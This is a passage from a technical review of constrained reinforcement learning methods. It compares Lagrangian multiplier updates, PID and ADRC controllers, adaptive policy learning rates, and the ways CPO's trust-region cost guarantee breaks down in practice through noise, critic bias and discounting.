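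Both rules started at $\lambda=1$, and the sweep suggested 4.67. With 20,000 steps per update, a run has 1,750 updates. PID's integral term could raise $\lambda$ to 4.67 only if cost averaged 21 over the limit for the entire run. Cost was 17 over at the end, so $\lambda$ may still have been rising. With cost 21 over the limit, the standard update's plain formula would raise $\lambda$ by the same amount in five updates.

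The proportional term was too small to matter, because an excess of 17 added only 0.0017 to $\lambda$. $K_P$ and $K_I$ were equal in this study, whereas $K_P$ was 100 times $K_I$ in the reward-scale test by Stooke and colleagues. The experiment therefore hardly tested the damping that PID is meant to provide, and mainly compared a fast integral controller with a slow one.

A slow controller does well if it starts near the right value. At a limit of 25, the suggested multiplier was between 0.73 and 1.70 on six of the eight tasks, close to the starting value of 1. PID met the limit on four of those six and had the best feasible return on all four.

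### How the choice of limit changes the result

On Point Goal, raising the cost limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the standard update's return. On Hopper, raising it from 25 to 400 left the return at 1,683 but increased the cost by 333. The fixed multiplier reached 1,980 at a somewhat higher cost, so a higher return was probably possible. A benchmark that used only one of these limits would give very different results for the same algorithm.

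Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every task at two or more limits, chosen from steep and flat parts of its frontier. They suggest 15 and 40 for Point Goal, 50 and 150 for Point Button, and 5 and 400 for Ant. They don't suggest the customary 25 for any task. They also point out that results vary so much between seeds that a method can meet the limit on average while individual runs break it, and they ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

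### Matching the policy's learning rate to λ

The best step size for the policy also depends on $\lambda$. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car. A policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when $\lambda$ was fixed at 1, but worse when it was fixed at 5. Since $\lambda$ changes during training, no constant learning rate is right throughout.

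The reason is that a larger multiplier can make the objective more sharply curved. If the gradient of return changes at a rate of at most $L_R$ as the weights move, and the gradient of cost at a rate of at most $L_C$, the gradient of the Lagrangian can change at a rate of up to $L_R+\lambda L_C$. The best step size in their analysis shrinks accordingly. They derive two versions for the policy's learning rate,

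$$\eta=\frac{H_1}{\lambda+H_2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta=\frac{H_1'}{(\lambda+H_2')^2},$$

with constants that the user sets. With their values ($H_1=0.001$, $H_2=3$), the first formula gives 0.00033 at $\lambda=0$ and 0.000125 at $\lambda=5$. Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$, as many versions of PPO-Lagrangian do, has a similar purpose, but an optimizer such as Adam largely cancels that division because it normalizes gradients.

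The convergence proof assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's weights, which Chen and colleagues concede is generally false in reinforcement learning. Its safety guarantee covers only the average over all policies produced during training.

The experiments used four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a limit of 10 and five runs each, and PID control for $\lambda$ in every case. With one set of constants for all tasks, both formulas beat four constant learning rates on the two Circle tasks and roughly matched the best constant rate on the two Run tasks. Chen and colleagues then scaled all the rates on Car Run by factors from 0.2 to 4:

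| Policy learning rate | Lowest and highest return | Average return | Average cost | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 421–545 | 514 | 9.0 | 5 of 8 |
| First formula | 502–548 | 529 | 11.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Second formula | 510–548 | 531 | 9.9 | 5 of 8 |

The adaptive rates made the return less sensitive to tuning, mainly by avoiding the poor result at the lowest constant rate. They did not make the policy meet the limit more often.

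### ADRC-Lagrangian

PID control has three gains to tune, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* presents a method intended to set them automatically. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an engineering method that estimates everything pushing a system off course and corrects for it. The paper applies ADRC to $\lambda$, making two changes to PID.

The first is a moving target. Early in training cost is often far above the limit, and demanding $d$ at once makes $\lambda$ jump. ADRC-Lagrangian instead tracks a curve $r(t)$ that starts at the current cost and settles at the limit. If cost starts at 85 and isn't changing, the curve is

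$$r(t)=25+60\,(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}.$$

With $c_r=0.1$ and time counted in updates, the target is 69 after 10 updates, 49 after 20 and 27 after 50.

The second change is an observer, a running estimate of the disturbance, with a gain $\omega$ that the method chooses from recent changes in cost. After substituting the estimate into the control rule, the paper arrives at

$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\int e\,dt-\ddot r,\qquad e=J_C-r.$$

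The observer no longer appears as a separate quantity, leaving PID control around a moving target plus a term for the target's acceleration. All three gains depend on $\omega$. With the paper's settings ($k_p=0.1$, $k_d=0.01$), $\omega=1$ would give an integral gain of 0.1 and a derivative gain of 1.01. The PID baseline used 0.01 for both, so stronger gains may explain part of ADRC-Lagrangian's advantage.

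The tests covered 12 tasks and four learning algorithms, with five seeds and a limit of 25. With PPO, the share of training episodes over the limit was as follows on four of the tasks, with average training cost in brackets:

| Task | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Button | 89.8% (84.1) | 85.1% (69.0) | 50.2% (34.2) |
| Car Circle | 46.7% (33.5) | 52.8% (31.2) | 21.4% (18.9) |
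| Racecar Goal | 80.9% (54.2) | 72.3% (49.0) | 47.1% (30.1) |
| Racecar Push | 57.9% (35.5) | 70.8% (49.7) | 47.3% (29.4) |

ADRC had the fewest violations on all four tasks, although its average cost was still over the limit on three. PID did worse than the standard update on Racecar Push, so its extra terms don't always help. Results were weaker with DDPG and TD3, which reuse old data. With both algorithms, the standard update had a lower cost than ADRC on Racecar Button.

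Some of the added safety comes from staying further below the limit. On Hopper with a speed limit, PPO with PID already averaged a cost of 23.9 during training. ADRC lowered this to 17.4 but earned 15% less reward. With TRPO, ADRC lowered cost from 24.4 to 12.0 and reward by 25%. A PID controller with a stricter limit might have done the same, but the paper doesn't test this. In a separate evaluation of the final Hopper policies, ADRC had both lower cost and higher reward than PID.

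The paper presents ADRC as robust to its settings, but the results in its appendix are less favourable. With PPO on Car Push, the standard update broke the limit in 46% of episodes, and ADRC with $k_p=1$ broke it in 86%. As $c_r$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 in equal steps, ADRC's rate was 45%, 16%, 57%, 12% and 34%. This irregular pattern suggests that chance had a large effect. PID was sensitive too, and its rate on the same task ranged from 51% to nearly 100% as its derivative gain varied.

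The published tables are also inconsistent. The main table's Car Push results for TRPO, DDPG and TD3 reappear in the appendix as results for Car Goal, with the standard-update and PID results swapped for DDPG and TD3. On Racecar Goal, PPO's violation rate rose from 33% to 54% in one case and 65% in the other when either the moving target or the automatic gain was removed, but the tables differ on which removal produced which figure. The PPO results in the table above are consistent throughout the paper.

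### Fixed and learned multipliers in language models

The same question arises when developers train language models to reason within a length budget, where the cost is response length. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, compared a constant $\lambda$ with one that adapted from the same starting value. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a target of 4,000 tokens, the adaptive $\lambda$ gave 33.9% accuracy on mathematics problems with 5,873 tokens per answer, against 31.5% and 6,635 for the constant. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the adaptive $\lambda$ was better on both accuracy and length at a target of 12,000 tokens and about equal at 8,000. The test shows that adapting an untuned penalty helps, but it didn't include a tuned constant. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for a fixed penalty in safety training, on the grounds that Lagrangian guarantees hold only on average and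 that averaging the weights of large models isn't feasible.

### What a simple baseline depends on

Ray and colleagues' 2019 results gave Lagrangian methods a reputation as simple baselines that work. The update adds one line of code to PPO or TRPO, but its result depends on where $\lambda$ starts, how fast it moves and the chosen limit. In the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, $\lambda^\star$ varies so widely that a starting value can be far from the right one. If Adam applies the standary update, as in SafePO, moving $\lambda$ from 1 to 7.95, the value required for Point Button at a limit of 10, takes about 200 updates, or 4 million steps, at a learning rate of 0.035. A run of 2.5 million steps would end before then, and the algorithm would look unsafe.

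A Lagrangian baseline may therefore perform poorly only because it was badly tuned. This applies to the 2017 test and to later papers that left the baseline at its default settings. PID's results may also depend on tuning, since it looked like a clear improvement when its inventors chose the gains but like one option among several when other teams chose them.

A plot of $\lambda$ during training can often show what went wrong. If $\lambda$ is still rising when training stops and cost is over the limit, the learning rate was too low or the run too short. If $\lambda$ stays at a cap while cost remains high, the cap is too low. If $\lambda$ and cost oscillate, a proportional term may damp them. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a real weakness of the method when a paper reports only final return and cost.

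## Where the trust-region guarantee is lost in practice

CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at every update, so a badly chosen learning rate for $\lambda$ can't explain why CPO exceeded the limit in Safety Gym. The more likely causes are differences between the update in the theorem and the one in the code.

| The theorem assumes | The code uses | Likely effect on true cost |
|---|---|---|
| The exact cost of the current policy | An average over a batch of episodes | Too high after some batches, too low after others |
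| Exact cost advantages | Estimates that rely on a learned critic | Too high if the critic underestimates danger |
| The exact predicted cost | A linear approximation from noisy gradients | Too high, on average, when reward and cost conflict |
| An update that can meet the limit | A recovery step when no such update exists | Above the limit until recovery ends |
| A limit on discounted cost | Often a limit on the undiscounted episode total | Depends on when in the episode the cost occurs |
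| An average KL divergence within $\delta$ | The same condition, checked on the batch | Small |

### Noise in the measured cost

Each batch contains 30 episodes for the Point and Car robots in Safety Gym. If episode cost has a standard deviation of 30, the batch average has a standard error of about 5.5, and a policy with a true average cost of 30 appears to be below the limit of 25 in about 18% of batches.

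The average estimate in those batches is about 22, so CPO would treat the policy as 3 under the limit and might take a step that raises its true cost to 33. The next batch would probably reveal the problem, since a policy with a true cost of 33 appears feasible only 7% of the time. The opposite mistake is just as common, because a policy with a true cost of 20 appears over the limit in 18% of batches. This noise can make the cost swing around the limit, but it doesn't explain a steady excess.

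Selection makes such errors one-sided. Suppose an engineer tests ten policies, each with a true cost of 30, on separate batches and installs the highest-earning one that appears feasible. There is an 86% chance that at least one will appear feasible. The engineer discards every policy whose cost looks too high, so overestimates can't offset underestimates.

Estimation error also affects the direction of CPO's step. An error in the measured cost affects every direction equally, but errors in the cost gradient make some directions look safer than they are. Because CPO maximizes reward under the estimated constraint, it favours directions that raise reward and happen to look safe in that batch.

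### How gradient noise lowers CPO's multiplier

The earlier two-weight example shows the effect if we add a third weight that has no true influence on reward or cost. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta=0.005$, with true gradients $g=(3,4,0)$ and $b=(5,0,0)$. For a policy exactly at the limit, CPO's multiplier is

$$\lambda=\frac{r}{s}=\frac{g^\top b}{b^\top b}=\frac{15}{25}=0.6,$$

and the step leaves cost unchanged.

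Suppose that noise changes the estimated cost gradient to $(5,0,8.66)$. The numerator is still 15, but the denominator rises to 100, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.15. CPO's step becomes $(0.047,\,0.084,\,-0.027)$. This step is predicted to leave cost unchanged but actually raises it by 0.24, compared with 0.30 for a TRPO step that ignores cost.

The result would be the same if the false component were −8.66, because $s$ depends on its square, so noise that averages to zero can still raise cost on average. If the noise is perpendicular to both true gradients, $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true cost gradients. Here $\kappa$ is 0.5, so $\lambda$ is a quarter of its correct value. With four times as much data, $\lambda$ would be about 0.34.

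The line search can't detect this error because it checks the step against the same batch. If every update had an error of this size, cost would settle about 0.69 above the limit, where CPO's corrections would only offset the unintended increases.

This calculation is an inference about CPO. It assumes that the errors in the two gradients are unrelated, which may not hold because both gradients come from the same episodes. Achiam and colleagues had a related problem in 2017 with the ant and the humanoid, where their code at first greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. They fixed this by lowering the GAE setting $\omega$ for the cost advantage from 1 to 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well. Lower values usually reduce noise but make errors in the critic matter more.

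More data would reduce the noise but would not make the guarantee strict. Milosevic and colleagues write that CPO satisfies its constraints as the number of samples goes to infinity, but the theorem allows the policy to violate them even then. In the hall-and-room example, the robot reaches nearly twice its limit with perfect data.

### Early diagnostic studies of TRPO and PPO

Two studies of unconstrained training measured several of these errors directly. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) stopped PPO and TRPO at several points in training and repeatedly estimated the reward gradient from about 2,000 steps of data, the usual amount at the time. They compared these estimates with a near-exact gradient computed from up to ten million steps. On the simulated humanoid, the estimates pointed in a very different direction from the near-exact gradient,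 and the match got worse as training progressed. Some estimates were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with it, although the reward kept rising.

The critic's predictions were also inaccurate, differing by about 50% from the returns that the policies actually earned. The critic fitted its training targets well, but those targets include its own earlier predictions, so a close fit does not guarantee accuracy. Even so, agents trained with a critic earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one.

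The study also compared the surrogate with the true reward along the direction of each update. The two agreed early in training, but later, steps that increased the surrogate often reduced the true reward. With far more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, while steps that increased PPO's surrogate still reduced the true reward.

Achiam suspected that a wrong surrogate caused CPO's violations in Safety Gym. The TRPO result suggests that, if cost behaves like reward, much of the error may come from too little data, and less from the surrogate's use of the old policy's states. This is uncertain because Ilyas and colleagues did not study cost, and their batches were about a fifteenth the size of those in Safety Gym, which would make the noise roughly four times as large. Their trust-region radii, from 0.04 to 0.13, were also larger than the 0.01 in CPO's original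 experiments, so the surrogate had to predict the effects of larger policy changes.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) checked whether TRPO and PPO stay inside their trust regions in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. On the humanoid task, TRPO kept the average KL divergence at its bound, even on data not used in the update. This is one condition of CPO's theorem that the code can meet. Well-tuned PPO also kept the average divergence low, but some action probabilities changed by more than its clipping range. The clip is inactive at the start of each update, so how far the policy moves depends heavily on the optimizer and its learning rate.

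Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation details explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. They identified nine details in a standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They tested all 16 combinations of four of these on two robots, tuning the learning rate separately for each combination. They also added such details to TRPO and removed them from PPO, and found that the details affected reward more than the choice between a PPO step and a TRPO step did. Implementation details can also distort a comparison of CPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which may be one reason CPO's ranking changed between libraries.

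### Cost estimates that are too low

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* tested the cost critic during training with CPO and PID-Lagrangian. It compared the critic's estimates of future discounted cost from various states with the true values, calculated by averaging over 1,000 episodes with the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments.

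The paper's explanation starts from Q-learning, which estimates a state's value from its best available action. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 with probability 3/4 and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost therefore makes the state look safer than it is.

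This doesn't fully explain the bias in CPO or PPO, whose critics learn from the actions the policy took, without searching for the lowest-cost action. For policy-based methods, the paper borrows an argument from TD3, which follows the critic's gradient directly. That argument assumes that the critic already underestimates the current policy's cost. A simpler cause may be that a new critic network's predictions typically start near zero while the true costs are positive, and its estimates can lag again whenever cost rises.

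The effect on the policy depends on which states the critic gets wrong. If its cost estimate is 5 too low in every state, a one-step cost advantage changes by only 0.05 at $\gamma=0.99$, because the errors for the current and next states nearly cancel. But if the estimate is 5 too low only at the edge of a hazard, the advantage of moving there is 4.95 too low, and the policy will go there too often. The published plots show the overall gap over time, without separating dangerous states from safe ones.

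The paper's correction, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$th of the ten most similar stored states. MICE computes these distances on compressed versions of the states. It normalizes the extra cost and multiplies it by a weight that rises when the critic's estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. The weight also shrinks as training goes on, so the extra cost fades.

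The team added MICE to CPO and PID-Lagrangian and trained for 10 million steps with six seeds and a limit of 25. The tasks were navigation and running with a speed limit. MICE brought the critic's estimates close to the true values and reduced violations for both algorithms, usually with similar or higher reward. The team reports exceptions on Car Goal, where plain CPO got more reward but exceeded the limit, and on Ant and HalfCheetah, where plain PID-Lagrangian did the same. The paper shows the results as learning curves and has no table of violation sizes.

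These tests show that the whole correction works, but not that removing the bias is what makes it work. MICE also warns the robot before it enters a hazard, much like the failure predictor in the 2017 CPO experiments. Its constraint includes the extra cost, so it also has a safety margin. The paper's own bound shows this:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

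where $I$ is the new policy's expected discounted extra cost, including the weight. In the PID-Lagrangian version, the extra cost also enters the rule that sets $\lambda$, so the multiplier rises sooner.

Two further tests narrow the possible explanations. In the first, the team replaced the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. This lowered reward, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3, so a larger cost estimate is not enough by itself. In the second, the team trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, adapting TD3's method for reward. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and MICE stayed closer to the limit. Neither test separates the effect of an accurate critic from that of an early warning about hazards. A test could separate them by correcting the critic's estimates while leaving the costs and the limit unchanged.

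Ray and colleagues identified memory as a promising direction in 2019. They argued that an agent without stored experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them, which limits how safe its training can be.

### Infeasible policies and undiscounted limits

CPO's theorem does not cover recovery steps, during which cost can stay above the limit for many updates. Noise can also trigger unnecessary recovery steps, which sacrifice reward. Using hysteresis to decide when recovery ends made both CPO and C-TRPO safer.

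Discounting creates a different mismatch, because the theorem limits discounted cost while Safety Gym limits the total cost over an episode. Suppose a robot spends 100 steps in a hazard, starting at step 500 of a 1,000-step episode. At $\gamma=0.99$, its discounted cost is about 0.42, which is below a discounted limit of 2.5, but its episode total is 100, four times the limit of 25. If the robot instead spent just the first 25 steps in a hazard, its discounted cost would be about 22, which exceeds the discounted limit, even though its episode total would be exactly at the limit.

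Practical code often falls between the two definitions. For example, Milosevic and colleagues describe an estimate of predicted cost that averages discounted advantages over the batch but weights every state equally, however late it comes in the episode. Late hazards therefore get more weight than they do in the theorem.

The predicted change in cost must also be on the same scale as the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, if a policy's cost rises evenly by 0.01 per time step, its discounted cost rises by about 1, but its total over 1,000 steps rises by 10. A program that compared the discounted prediction with an undiscounted limit would therefore allow updates that raise the total by up to ten times the remaining margin while the policy was under the limit. Above the limit, it would reduce cost more than necessary. None of the tests described here isolates the effect of discounting,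 so its share of CPO's violations is unknown.

### Which errors feedback can correct

If the true change in cost exceeds the predicted change by the same amount, $e$, at every update, CPO settles at a cost of $d+e$, above the limit $d$, because each new calculation repeats the error. A Lagrangian method instead adjusts $\lambda$ based on measured cost. The error changes the $\lambda$ needed to meet the limit, but $\lambda$ can settle at a positive value only when measured cost equals $d$.

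The same difference appears in the noisy-gradient example, where the correct multiplier is 0.6 but CPO calculates 0.15 when the policy is at the limit. CPO's formula gives 0.6 only when cost is 0.69 over the limit, so it can maintain the correct multiplier only while the constraint is violated. A Lagrangian method with the same noisy gradient can reach 0.6 and stay there after the violation ends. CPO's multiplier depends mainly on the current excess, while a Lagrangian multiplier also accumulates past excesses.

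This feedback doesn't help when the cost measurement itself is biased. If a robot's sensor misses one unsafe step in five, a true cost of 31.25 appears as 25. Both methods would then stop correcting the policy while it was still 6.25 over the limit. With a limit of 25 and no sampling noise, the methods would settle at these true costs:

| Persistent error | CPO | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
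| None | 25 | 25 |
| Each update raises cost by 5 more than predicted | 30 | 25 |
| The sensor misses one unsafe step in five | 31.25 | 31.25 |

The Lagrangian column assumes that $\lambda$ has time to adjust, is not capped too low, and does not oscillate, and that increasing it reduces cost. If the critic is wrong about which actions are dangerous, a larger $\lambda$ only gives its mistakes more weight. A better cost critic could therefore help PID-Lagrangian as well as CPO, even though PID-Lagrangian adjusts $\lambda$ from measured cost.

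The arithmetic follows from the two update rules, but we can only infer that it contributes to the Safety Gym results, because the published curves do not compare predicted and measured cost at each update. A direct test would give CPO a similar memory by lowering its target after repeated violations and changing nothing else in the algorithm.

### The case for the theory

The theorem is still useful when these assumptions fail. It gave Achiam and colleagues a reason to constrain predicted cost and to limit the average KL divergence, which TRPO's code can do accurately. It also shows that the error depends mainly on how far the policy moves, how much its actions change future cost, and how long those effects last. A designer can use this information even when the numerical bound is too large to guarantee anything.

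The theory has also led to fixes that worked in experiments. Achiam and colleagues expected approximation errors, so they added a safety margin, which removed almost all of CPO's remaining excess on the two ant tasks. C-TRPO builds its trust region by adding a barrier, an idea from optimization and safe control, to the geometry behind TRPO's KL divergence. This reduced cost regret even without hysteresis, although adding noise to the cost estimates weakened the protection.

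CPO met every speed limit in the two large benchmark comparisons, and C-TRPO's largest gains were also on speed-limit tasks. Both results are consistent with the view that trust-region methods work best when cost is easy to predict, though speed-limit tasks differ from navigation tasks in other ways too.
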